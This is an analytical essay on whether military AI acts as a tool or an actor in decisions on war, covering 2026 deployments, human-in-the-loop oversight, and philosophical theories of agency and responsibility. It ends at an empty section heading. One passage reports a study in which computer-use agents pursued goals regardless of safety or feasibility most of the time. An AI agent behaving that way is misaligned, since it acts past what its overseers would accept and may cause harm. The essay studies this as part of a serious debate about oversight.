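# Whether AI Is a Tool or a New Actor in Strategic Security Decisions

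## Who makes strategic security decisions and where AI enters them

A strategic security decision is a choice by a state's political or top military leaders about going to war, deterring an adversary, escalating or ending a conflict, or setting security policy. These leaders depend on the work of many people below them, and armed forces now use artificial intelligence (AI) for parts of that work. Software sorts intelligence, helps draft plans, tracks supplies and proposes targets. The question is whether AI is still a tool, whose effects are attributable to the people who design, authorise and use it, or has become an actor, an entity to which one can ascribe actions. The answer may depend on which sense of "tool" or "actor" is meant, since both words have several.

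Events in 2026 made this a practical question. In January the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to become an "AI-first" force. In June NATO's AI platform for military headquarters met the alliance's technical requirements for full operation. M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory in Canberra, gives a deeper reason for asking the question in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). Smith defines strategy as calculating how to relate ends to means, for political purposes, under uncertainty and against others who respond. Smith argues that earlier military technologies mainly changed the means, while AI also affects how people interpret their purposes, which assumptions they question and which courses of action they compare. Smith presents this as a difference of degree, which seems right, since maps and filing systems also shaped what general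 staffs thought about.

### From information to order

Brookings' *The implications of artificial intelligence for national security strategy*, an essay from the later years of the US war in Afghanistan, raises the question of whether the United States should use force if Russian proxies attack Eastern Europe. Long before a president has to answer, intelligence agencies collect satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from people on the ground. Analysts use this material to assess who the fighters are, who commands them and what Moscow will do next. Military staffs and civilian officials then turn the assessment into options, each with an estimate of the forces, time and risk involved. Ministers and senior commanders debate the options and may discard some before the head of government sees any. The head of government chooses, in some states only with the consent of a cabinet or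 parliament. The defence ministry and commanders issue orders, units carry them out, and their reports go back to the analysts, who reassess the situation.

The Brookings essay groups this work into diagnosis, decision-making and assessment, which means checking later whether the diagnosis and decision still hold. Diagnosis can settle much before anyone formally makes a decision. In 2012, according to the essay, many senior US policymakers believed that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, was badly losing his civil war. They had relied on an analogy with Libya and misjudged how much Assad and the regional powers had at stake. This misdiagnosis affected every option that followed, though nobody had delegated a decision to a machine. Software that helps with diagnosis can therefore affect a strategic decision even if it plays no part in the final choice.

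### Levels of decision, and the start of a war

Military writers distinguish strategic, operational and tactical decisions, and the 2026 US campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, shows the difference. The decision to go to war was strategic. Planning the campaign's phases and allocating aircraft among them was operational. Picking out one launcher and hitting it was tactical. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, praised the AI-enabled system for helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. He was describing tactical work on a very large scale, and although the figure indicates the speed of targeting, it doesn't show how Washington decided to go to war.

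The levels affect one another. Operators who plan with AI will draw up different military options from operators who plan without it, and those options go up to strategic decision-makers. For this reason, the Brookings essay calls it dangerous to treat the operational use of AI as separate from strategy.

Decisions about the resort to force, meaning whether to start or join an armed conflict, are also distinct from decisions about the conduct of war, meaning how to fight it. The United Nations Charter prohibits the resort to force, with explicit exceptions, while international humanitarian law governs conduct. Public argument about military AI has mostly concerned conduct, above all autonomous weapons and programs that recommend targets. In *Computer says, “war”*, the introduction to a collection of research articles on AI and the decision to go to war, Erskine and Miller (2026) argue that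 scholars and governments should also examine the resort to force, which efforts at regulation have largely overlooked. This distinction does not match the division into levels, because governments also make strategic decisions after the resort to force, such as escalating a war or offering a ceasefire.

### How AI could reach the decision to go to war

Erskine and Miller expect existing AI to affect the resort to force by two routes: automated self-defence and decision support.

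In automated self-defence, a state authorises a machine in advance to respond to signs of attack without waiting for a person, because the attack may unfold faster than people can confer. The machine's response may itself start a war. Erskine and Miller mention encounters between uncrewed submarines or aircraft, and automatic replies to cyber attacks. In a scenario they take from the legal scholar Ashley Deeks, a clash between autonomous underwater vehicles escalates partly because one system cannot interpret a warning shot as a signal. Human leaders still make a choice in such cases, but they make it earlier and in general terms, when they set the conditions for a response without knowing the incident that will meet them.

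A decision-support system gathers information, makes predictions, or proposes or ranks options, and leaves the formal choice to a person. It might estimate that an adversary will attack within a month, or rank possible responses. Erskine and Miller cite reports that the consultancy Rhombus Power, and contractors working with US special forces, have tested machine learning (software that finds patterns in past data) for anticipating attacks. Some people at lower levels may lose their part in the decision, but a human leader still makes the final one.

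AI agents came later and do not fit neatly into either decision support or automated action. An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, plans its own steps and carries them out with other software. A staff officer might ask a decision-support program how many days of fuel a division has left, but could tell an agent to prepare options for reinforcing the division. The agent would then select the databases to search, run the simulations, draft the movement orders and, if its permissions allowed, send them. Those permissions determine whether the agent works as decision support or as automated action, and an administrator can change them in an afternoon. Erskine and Miller see a similar risk in the commercial models now entering military systems. These will serve mainly as decision support, but connecting them to command systems creates the technical conditions for automated escalation.

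### In, on and out of the loop

Three terms describe the human role in an automated process. With a human *in the loop*, a person must approve any action before it happens. With a human *on the loop*, the system chooses an action and carries it out while people watch and can abort it. With humans *out of the loop*, the system runs without interference or oversight once someone has set it up. Decision support keeps a human in the loop by definition. Automated self-defence puts people on the loop, or out of it when events move too fast for anyone to intervene.

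Soldiers already talk about choosing between these arrangements according to the task. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the AI chief of NATO's Maven team, told SIGNAL Media in *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* that machines must pass data straight to other machines and "the human can only get involved when they have to". He also said humans must keep enough agency to turn a fight that is going badly. He was speaking about land combat, where delay can kill, and not about a cabinet's decision on war.

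*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026), a short paper from the US National Defense University, argues that human authority should move between positions as tempo and the risk of escalation change. Annett would keep a human in the loop for commitments that are hard to reverse and on the loop where speed matters. She adds a *near-the-loop* position, from which people continuously influence how the system frames a problem and which thresholds it applies. This addition is useful because thresholds set before a crisis may matter more than approvals given during one. The scheme also assumes that someone can tell during a crisis which position the situation calls for.

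The "in the loop" vocabulary suits a single action, such as firing a missile, better than a decision with many stages. A president may be in the loop when making the final choice, even though software has sorted the evidence with little human review. There may also be several loops. Erskine and Miller point out that the US intelligence community consists of 18 organisations, many of them rivals, and that each may build its own AI systems. A leader in a nuclear crisis could then receive conflicting AI-generated assessments, or one consolidated paper that hides the disagreement.

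### What armed forces had deployed by late 2026

NATO's Maven Smart System is the clearest case outside the United States. Made by the US company Palantir, it links the alliance's command and control systems, the networks headquarters use to follow events and direct forces. It reached full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, according to *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability* (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, 2026). NATO's security board also cleared it for the classified network, so NATO can use it in real missions as well as exercises. It can run various AI models, including those from Meta and the French company Mistral. *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that NATO built and fielded more than 50 applications on it during 2025.

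"Full capability" here means that the software met the requirements of Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, not that officers rely on it. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of one of NATO's operational headquarters, told Janes (2026) that "we are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us". By the summer the system had more than 10,000 users, but in November its director, Colonel Arnel David, complained to Forces News, in *Melting the frozen middle* (2026), that mid-ranking officers still preferred PowerPoint. The governments of the 32 member states, not these headquarters, decide whether to go to war.

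The United States has gone furthest, at least in public. Hegseth set up seven projects in a memorandum of 9 January 2026, published by the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. One project, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth also calls for the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of public release. He tells the department to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning an imperfect fit between what an AI system does and what people intend it to do.

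Another of the seven projects, GenAI.mil, gives military and civilian staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported the addition of ChatGPT for unclassified work at the end of August. Officials have given different figures for its use. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes James Mazol, a senior research official, who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used it and about half a million did so nearly every day. A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported the higher number. By either figure, most of the workforce has tried it. Staff have also built some 100,000 agents on the platform. Much of this use is back-office work, and the counts of users and agents do not show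 how many are involved in military planning, let alone decisions about war.

The US version of Maven is used closer to the fighting. According to Mazol, it had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. Its use of a government version of the chatbot Grok during operations against Iran became public through court filings in June. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, describes its spread into logistics, readiness and budgeting. Stanley said in September that the department was "really good" at tactical uses but not yet good at connecting supply and procurement data for a war lasting months.

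In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, in line with a wider change in federal vocabulary. Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that some experts consider the new vocabulary more aspirational than accurate. Outsiders cannot tell from the name what the systems do. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that experts are asking the office to publish the kind of information its predecessor used to supply.

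The public knows much less about China. In 2024, researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defense University built an AI commander that acts as commander-in-chief in large war simulations. The Chinese military's news site, 中国军网, follows the American programme and has published *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* ("US Military Uses Maven System to Drive Intelligent Transformation"). This is evidence of research and of close attention to a rival, but it does not establish whether Chinese headquarters use a system comparable to Maven.

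### Documented and expected uses

Public evidence of AI use is good at the two ends of the chain described above. Intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse information, and Erskine and Miller note that it already contributes indirectly to decisions on whether to use force through this work. US forces have used it to find and process targets in a major war. In the middle, where staffs write options for political leaders, the evidence is mostly exercises, announced projects and companies' promises. For example, when Palantir arranged in November 2024 to supply Anthropic's Claude models to US defence and intelligence agencies, it advertised help for officials "in their decision-making processes".

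There is no publicly documented case of a government going to war on an AI system's recommendation, or of an automated defence starting a war. Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in such decisions "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that this claim remains speculative and say they already see its beginnings. They cite the spread of AI through other fields of decision-making, the fear of falling behind rivals, and technology companies' commercial interest in military work. These are good reasons to expect adoption, but weaker evidence of how much weight a leader would give to the output.

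Governments deliberate about war in private and on classified networks, which limits what anyone can conclude from the lack of a known case. Mazol said in September 2026 that the Pentagon would next extend the most advanced commercial AI models to its secret and top secret systems, where much of the material used in strategic decisions circulates.

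## What it means to be a tool or an actor

Calling something a tool assigns the credit and blame for its effects to the people behind it. Something can be a tool in this sense no matter how clever or dangerous it is. A nuclear missile is a tool, and so is a program whose output surprises its own programmers, as long as someone is accountable for switching it on.

"Actor" is harder to define than "tool" because writers on AI use it in at least three senses. A *causal* actor makes a difference to what happens. A *goal-directed* actor behaves in ways that observers can best predict by attributing beliefs and aims to it. A *moral* actor can weigh reasons, and so can have duties and deserve blame. Each sense is more demanding than the one before. Only the moral sense conflicts directly with being a tool, because a system can make an enormous difference, and perhaps even pursue goals, while the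 people around it remain answerable for everything it does.

### Making a difference

The French sociologist Bruno Latour gave "actor" its widest meaning. In actor-network theory, the approach to sociology he helped found, an actor is anything that makes a difference to what others do. The test is to compare an activity with and without the thing. Slowing a car on a road with a speed bump differs from slowing it on a road without one, and running a company with bookkeeping differs from running it without. The speed bump and the ledger are therefore actors, or at least participants in the action. Latour thought that things can permit, encourage, suggest or block what people do without fully determining it, and that most sociologists had ignored this range between full causation and none.

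Latour extended the word "actor" to objects because an account of power that leaves them out cannot explain why power lasts. People who hold power through personal relations alone must keep renegotiating it, as baboons do in the field studies he cites. Human hierarchies last longer because physical things, which need no rest, help hold them in place.

By Latour's test, software in a military headquarters is an actor if officers would act differently with it switched off. They might act very differently, but a filing cabinet would also pass the test. In this causal sense, any program that people use is an actor in military decisions, so calling AI an actor is uninformative without specifying how much difference it makes and to which decisions.

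### Acting on beliefs and goals

It is useful to explain the behaviour of some things by what they want, though not that of a speed bump. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes three strategies for predicting behaviour. The *physical stance* uses what a thing is made of and the laws of nature, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. The *design stance* assumes that a thing will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Dennett holds that anything whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and extensively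 really does have beliefs and desires, and that there is no further fact to discover about whether it has them.

Dennett's intentional stance, which treats something as an agent with beliefs and desires, is useful when it improves prediction. In chess, it narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen that a sensible opponent would consider. The stance can look far too generous because it also fits the lectern in Dennett's lecture room, which could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there. Dennett replies that describing the lectern this way yields no prediction that the audience did not already have.

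Another worry is that agency then depends on the observer's ignorance, since a good enough physicist would never need the intentional stance. Dennett answers by imagining Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he orders 500 shares of General Motors. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order, with the same effect on the market. To describe that pattern, they would have to talk about beliefs and wants.

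According to Christian List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, an intentional agent must have states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings in light of both. For List, successfully predicting a system's behaviour from the intentional stance is good evidence that it has these states, but does not constitute having them. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) compares this predictive success to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but is not itself the ability to drive.

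List also sets a higher threshold. He would describe a system as making choices only where that description explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives do. A chess computer falls short because one can describe it as a rule that maps each position on the board to the next. Dennett, by contrast, is willing to say that the same computer leaves your knight alone because it "knows" it would lose a rook by taking it. List concedes that if engineers need the program's objective to write down the rule, their description may still rely on a goal.

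*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* offers a helpful test for when to explain a thing's behaviour by what it wants. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different sensations. No single chemical explanation covers all and only these behaviours, but "it wants food" does. A thermostat closes its switch by the same mechanism every time, so the mechanism already covers every case without our saying that the thermostat wants the room warmer.

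Whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, meet List's conditions is disputed. A model may give inconsistent answers when the same question is worded differently, which counts against its having stable beliefs. But List cites work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that such models have internal representations of space and time that held steady across different prompts. The case is easier to make for agents built on top of language models. Some of these agents store their observations and goals as sentences in a text file, and *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that they have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories. They may not have them according to theories that tie belief to the particular workings of human psychology.

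People are also poor judges of purpose because they see it so easily. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that simple moving patterns can give the impression of living things with aims, and warns against treating the fact that a system invites such descriptions as evidence that they are true. Dennett could accept the warning, since his test is whether the descriptions predict anything. But according to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), behaviour alone identifies an agent's goal only under strong assumptions, including that the observer can see everything and can design the environments in which the agent acts. The researchers therefore also looked inside a language-model agent, and found that its actions broadly fitted its internal map and its goal.

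### Bearing duties and blame

A dog can want food and find a clever way to get it, but people don't hold it morally responsible for what it does. For an entity to be a moral agent, meaning one that is fit to be held responsible, List requires that it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgments, has reasonable access to the information it needs, and controls which option it takes. A moral agent need not be good; a court can convict a war criminal because he is a moral agent.

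The political theorist Toni Erskine has compared three possible kinds of moral agent in world politics. Individual human beings are the model case, though some, such as small children, do not qualify. Erskine follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in stressing that the threshold is modest. Adults count as moral agents despite incomplete knowledge, inconsistent reasoning and limited power to act, so an AI system need not be perfectly rational to qualify.

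Institutions can qualify too. Erskine's criteria are:

- an identity that is more than the sum of the members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit the group to a course some or all members would not have chosen, and that lets it reflect on its reasons;
- the means to turn decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states and many companies meet these criteria, as do some intergovernmental organisations, at least for a time. A "coalition of the willing" does not, because it has no procedure for deciding as a body, so blame for what it does must go to its member states. Recognising institutions as actors matters particularly for war, because individuals can fire shots or sign orders but only an organised body can wage a war.

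The last kind, the *synthetic moral agent*, is hypothetical. Erskine sees the main hurdle as reflexive autonomy, which is a system's ability to examine and revise its own code and aims, and to act on reasons of its own. Until a system can do this, its plans remain those of its engineers and operators. Reflexive autonomy is an inner capacity, separate from freedom of circumstance. A soldier with a gun to her head may be excused because she isn't free to refuse, but she is still a moral agent. In 2024 Erskine judged that no existing AI system had this capacity. More capable models have appeared since, but greater speed and broader knowledge don't make a system a moral agent unless it can also question the tasks it is given.

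List's test is less demanding than Erskine's in one respect. He thinks engineers might build moral agency into a machine by programming moral constraints or training it on examples of good decisions. Such a machine could judge an order to be wrong and refuse it without being able to revise the standards it used. It might pass List's test but would fail Erskine's. Erskine also sees a near-contradiction in wanting weapons that are both fully autonomous and certain to obey the laws of war, because an agent that can choose its own principles can choose bad ones. This disagreement matters more to AI's future status than any dispute about how intelligent the systems are.

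Erskine separates moral agents from *moral patients*, beings to whom others owe duties for their own sake. A baby is only a patient, while most adults are both. A state is an agent but not a patient, because it can do wrong but cannot suffer, and the limits on how others may punish it exist because of the people inside it. On Erskine's account, a synthetic moral agent would have no patients inside it, so nobody would wrong it by taking it apart. People do not always feel this way about machines. During a test of a many-legged robot built to clear mines by stepping on them, the colonel in charge watched it drag itself forward on its last leg and stopped the exercise as inhumane.

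### An earlier dispute about instruments

Scholars of international relations have already argued about whether something that states built to serve them could become an actor, in their case intergovernmental organisations such as the World Bank and the United Nations. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) criticised the leading theories for treating these bodies as "empty shells or impersonal policy machinery" for states to manipulate. Some theorists had accepted that the organisations were causal actors, meaning that they changed outcomes, for example by giving states better information about one another. But these theorists had not accepted that the organisations had purposes of their own.

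Barnett and Finnemore thought that detailed case studies refuted this picture. Researchers who studied the World Bank repeatedly found that it had an independent culture and agenda, and UN peacekeeping had an agenda that often put it in conflict with member states. They traced this independence to the deference bureaucracies receive for applying impersonal rules and to their control of expertise and information that others lack. Bureaucracies exercise much of the resulting power by sorting things into categories. The UN refugee agency's working definition of "refugee" shapes its staff's decisions in the field, which greatly affect thousands of lives. The World Bank's criteria for who counts as a peasant affected whose knowledge it took into account in its development projects.

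The hardest part of arguing that an international organisation is an actor was explaining where its own goals could come from. A lawyer has interests apart from a client's because the lawyer would be in business without that client. States found an international organisation and write its mission statement, so it is less obvious how its goals could differ from theirs. Barnett and Finnemore attributed the difference to professional norms and habits within the organisation that the founders never laid down. The same problem arises for an AI system whose developers set its objective. Departures from instructions are not enough to show that the system has goals of its own, because faulty machines also depart from instructions. The evidence would have to show that the departures serve some consistent aim.

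In *Rules for the World*, Barnett and Finnemore (2004) again rejected the view that these bodies are little more than instruments of states, but stressed that they can become obsessed with their own rules and defeat their own purposes. Using the first quantitative data set on the performance of such organisations, however, Lall argued in *Beyond Institutional Design* that the main obstacle to good performance was states pressing narrow national interests. Lall considered wayward officials a smaller problem and expected organisations with more autonomy over policy to perform better.

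The precedent of intergovernmental organisations applies only partly to AI, because these organisations are made up of people who can deliberate, object and resign. An organisation's capacity to respond to moral reasons may simply be the capacity of those people. List responds to this objection that some other mechanism might produce the same capacity in a machine. That may be so, but the World Bank is not evidence for it. The precedent does show that a body can gain power over its makers by controlling information and categories, without anyone having planned it.

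### Seven cases

Applying every sense of "actor" to the same things makes the senses easier to tell apart. The judgments in the table follow from the definitions above, and some are open to dispute.

| Case | Causal actor | Goal-directed actor | Moral agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Only as a limiting case | No |
| Phalanx naval gun | Yes | Barely | No |
| Supply-planning program | Yes | Disputed | No |
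| Model that summarises intelligence | Yes, perhaps greatly | Disputed, and only while running | No |
| AI agent that drafts and sends orders | Yes | Probably | No |
| Staff officer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ministry | Yes | Yes | Plausibly |

Dennett first grants the thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, then withdraws most of them because it has no concept of heat. Connected to other sensors and switches, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train. If an engineer gave it eyes to notice shivering occupants, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, its internal states would become increasingly hard to interpret as being about anything except heating that building. Dennett sees only differences of degree, some of them vast, between simple mechanisms and believers, with no "magic moment" at which one becomes the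 other.

The Phalanx is a 20-millimetre, radar-guided gun that protects warships against missiles and aircraft that get past their other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It can kill without a further human decision, which makes it the most alarming machine in the table. It is also one of the simplest to understand from the design stance, because someone who knows its settings and what its radar has picked up can predict what it will do with little need to ask what it wants.

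A supply-planning program that searches for the quickest way to deliver fuel to a division resembles the chess computer, and Dennett and List would probably disagree about it in the same way. The model that summarises intelligence is harder to classify, because it does nothing until someone gives it a document. List does not think this rules out agency, and compares systems that wait for a prompt to a hibernating animal whose agency is dormant. A system's greater influence does not imply greater agency, however. Whatever one concludes about the summarising model's goals, it may affect a decision on war far more than the Phalanx does, because it helps determine which warnings reach a minister and how strongly they are worded.

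Of the machines, the AI agent that drafts and sends orders is the most plausibly goal-directed. If one database is down, it may query another, and if a road is closed, it may replan the convoy. We can explain both steps by saying that it is trying to get the division reinforced, just as we explain the animal's behavior by saying that it wants food. List's own example is a military drone that watches a coastline for a long period and responds flexibly to threats nobody defined in advance.

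An agent can pursue goals in this way with very little judgment. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes tests of whether agents that operate ordinary computer software would pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or reliability. On average across the models tested, they did so 80.8% of the time. The tasks were designed to expose this fault, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so the figure is weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in daily use. The agents tested are still a good example of an entity that is plausibly goal-directed but plainly poor at weighing reasons.

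A staff officer given the same assignment can ask whether the reinforcement is lawful or wise, and can refuse. The officer is also the only moral patient in the table. A ministry has procedures for making decisions, persists over time and has the means to carry out what it decides. It therefore plausibly meets Erskine's criteria, though one might prefer to treat it as an organ of the state and blame the state instead.

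### Sliding from one sense to another

Software that changes the options reaching a minister takes part in the decision, in Latour's sense. People often conclude that it therefore shares responsibility for the war, but responsibility requires a capacity to weigh reasons, and changing the options doesn't show that the software has one. A filing cabinet can also affect which options reach the minister, so by the same reasoning it would share responsibility too. The word "autonomous" makes this mistake easier to make. Applied to the Phalanx, it means that the gun can fire without further human input, which Erskine calls autonomy in a very weak sense, but a reader who thinks of autonomous persons will take it to mean much more.

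If an AI agent pursues its objective by a route that nobody foresaw, it does not follow that the decision and the blame are its own, because many animals also pursue goals by unforeseen routes. The need for a culprit does not make the agent responsible either. List points out that if a hurricane causes great damage for which few people are to blame, the hurricane does not become responsible for the remainder.

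An AI system can be a tool in the full sense and still change what a government believes, as the example of the summarising model shows. Some people therefore err in the other direction when they reason that AI is "just a tool" because it is not a moral agent, which is true, and then treat its influence as negligible.

An AI system may also fit neither label. List, following the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, says a *responsibility gap* exists when an entity with only minimal agency does something for which no one else is fully responsible, but for which a normal human being would have been responsible had they done the same. His example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet no one was held legally responsible to a degree that seemed adequate. If an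 AI system caused harm in this way, it would not be a tool as defined here, because its effects could not properly be attributed to anyone, but that would not make it a moral agent. Some authors respond to such cases with the idea of shared agency, in which people and machines produce a decision together.

### What the label changes

If an AI system is considered a tool, investigators look for responsibility among the people around it. List argues that people can be responsible because they knowingly and willingly operated the system, authorised its use or designed it. He rejects the idea that unpredictability alone excuses them. To prevent gaps in responsibility, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be held responsible or legal representatives take on full responsibility for them. Otherwise a government could evade blame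 by saying that "the algorithm did it", which Erskine treats as misplaced responsibility. Where neither condition is realistic, List suggests strict liability, under which owners or operators pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Insurance and fines suit self-driving cars better than war, where no payment could make up for a mistaken attack. For strategic decisions, the useful part of List's proposal is that a named person accepts responsibility beforehand.

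The label also changes what testers look for. With a tool, they check whether it meets its specification. With a goal-directed system, they must also find out what it does when its goal becomes impossible, harmful or ambiguous, and whether it behaves the same way in surroundings unlike those of the test. If anyone proposed a system as a moral agent, testers would have to examine its judgment, much as an army examines an officer's. List notes that programmed rules are easier to verify but hard to write for every situation, while training on examples may come closer to human judgment but is harder to check in advance. He also cites a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder, that would let investigators reconstruct what a system had registered and done. Such a recorder would be valuable under any of these labels.

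Authority is separate from capability. A program may have permission to send a movement order, while the authority remains with the officer who granted the permission. Describing AI as an actor can blur this distinction. In 2017 a report for the European Parliament suggested that the most sophisticated robots might one day have the status of "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. This status would be a legal device, like the personhood of a company, and would not show that the robot could weigh reasons. The history of international organisations suggests that AI could also gain authority less formally. Barnett and Finnemore argue that bureaucracies gain power partly by presenting themselves as neutral experts who merely serve others. A ministry gives a model similar authority, without any basis in law, when it treats the model's output as the neutral view and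 expects human dissenters to argue against it.

Adversaries form their own view of whether a machine's act reflects its government's intentions. If an automated gun shoots down an aircraft, the other side may conclude that someone ordered the shot, that it followed from a standing policy, or that the gun malfunctioned, and each conclusion calls for a different response. A government that blames its software will find it hard to persuade a rival, because a government that had ordered the attack would have good reason to say the same. Barnett and Finnemore describe a related problem for UN officials, who work hard to avoid appearing to be the instrument of any great power because their influence depends on being seen as independent. A state that wants rivals to distinguish its machines' acts from its leaders' intentions would likewise have to establish the distinction before a crisis, for instance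 by telling them which systems can fire or issue orders without a person's approval.

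## How AI in communications, logistics and operations shapes leaders' choices

Software that only sorts messages, works out whether ships can arrive in time or combines sensor data could still affect a decision on war. The argument that it does has four steps:

1. Leaders choose from what reaches them, meaning the reports they read and the options their staffs present.
2. AI increasingly selects what reaches them.
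3. Selection can settle a choice before anyone formally makes it.
4. The boundary between human and machine roles therefore moves, although the formal authority to decide stays where it was.

Annett and Giordano (2026) make a version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. They call the AI systems on US military networks "epistemic actors" because these systems affect what commanders know. On their account, AI determines which data count as valuable, which patterns come first and how options look to a commander. This is the causal sense of "actor", and it usefully specifies what kind of difference the software makes. Annett and Giordano don't treat AI as a moral agent, since they want commanders to remain responsible for decisions that AI has influenced. Their essay is an opinion piece and describes no case in which a system changed a commander's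 mind, so the argument depends on how sound each step is.

### What reaches a leader

Leaders cannot weigh a report they never see, but they have other ways to learn about a situation. They read newspapers, telephone other heads of government, question their briefers and can ask for more options than they were given. They also hold convictions that no report will change. In October 1962, President Kennedy's advisers first leaned towards air strikes on the Soviet missiles in Cuba and settled on a naval blockade only after days of private argument. Leaders depend most on what their staffs send them when they have little time, few sources of their own and no fixed view, as in a sudden crisis with an unfamiliar adversary.

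There is good evidence that material produced by AI now reaches the most senior leaders. By June 2025 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps, was circulating reports produced without human involvement. Its director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* that each is labelled "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. He wanted commanders, the secretary of defense and the president to know what they were looking at.

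In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, announced that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as produced without human involvement. According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis also promised analysts AI "coworkers" to sort material and flag trends. He said these would not do the analysts' thinking but would "help draft key judgments". Key judgments are the few sentences at the start of an assessment, and a busy minister may read nothing else, so whoever drafts them has a large say in which information reaches the minister.

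Legislators also receive AI-generated material. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials recommending GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform, for writing those reports. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, wants AI to help analysts search its huge stores of data. Its cybersecurity chief expects work that now takes days or weeks to go "much faster", according to *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

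None of this shows how much of what leaders read was selected by AI. One CIA report is a novelty, and the agency's count of more than 300 AI projects in 2025 does not show how many involve finished assessments. The public evidence supports saying that AI "increasingly" selects what reaches leaders, but not that it "mostly" does. Outsiders may also find the change hard to follow. Grand-Clément (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons*, identifies 18 "upstream" military tasks, which come before anyone selects and attacks a target. She suggests that AI is less visible in these tasks than in targeting, so decision-makers may find it less controversial and be more likely to adopt it.

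People filtered what leaders saw long before AI did. In February 2026 the CIA (2026) withdrew or substantially revised 19 reports from the previous decade, judging that they had not been independent of political considerations. Whether the reports were slanted or the review was, the slant came from people. No head of government has ever worked from unfiltered data, so Annett and Giordano's contrast between AI's priorities and "unfiltered situational data" is misleading. It is more useful to compare a filter made up of people with one made up partly of software.

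### Communications

Software for military communications can filter, translate, summarise and rank cables, intercepted conversations, letters and reports in many languages. Each of these operations can lose something different. A filter may drop a whole document. A translation may turn a conditional threat into an unconditional one, and a summary may reduce "will probably attack if the talks fail" to "plans to attack". Ranking removes nothing, but a reader who stops after the tenth item misses the rest, just as if they had been filtered out.

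NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI FELIX, a program that processes formal correspondence at NATO's headquarters for military innovation. Staff in the central office that receives and logs this correspondence used to tag each document with its author, classification and subject, then forward it to the right team. AI FELIX, which was trained on tens of thousands of documents, now does much of this work, handling hundreds of documents a day with little human input. NATO reports an 80% cut in processing time and says that the program tags and classifies documents better than people do.

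AI FELIX could most obviously fail by misrouting documents. If it filed a letter about a border incident under "exercises", the letter would go to the people who plan exercises, and the team that should have seen it would have no reason to look for it. NATO's public account gives the time saved but not the rate of misrouted documents. That rate may well be lower than the human rate, but anyone judging the system's effect on decisions would need both figures.

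NATO has also built AIDA, a chatbot that searches hundreds of thousands of files on its classified network and then writes an answer with citations. The citations let an officer check whether a document supports what AIDA wrote, but they don't show whether the search missed a relevant document.

### A worked example of filtering

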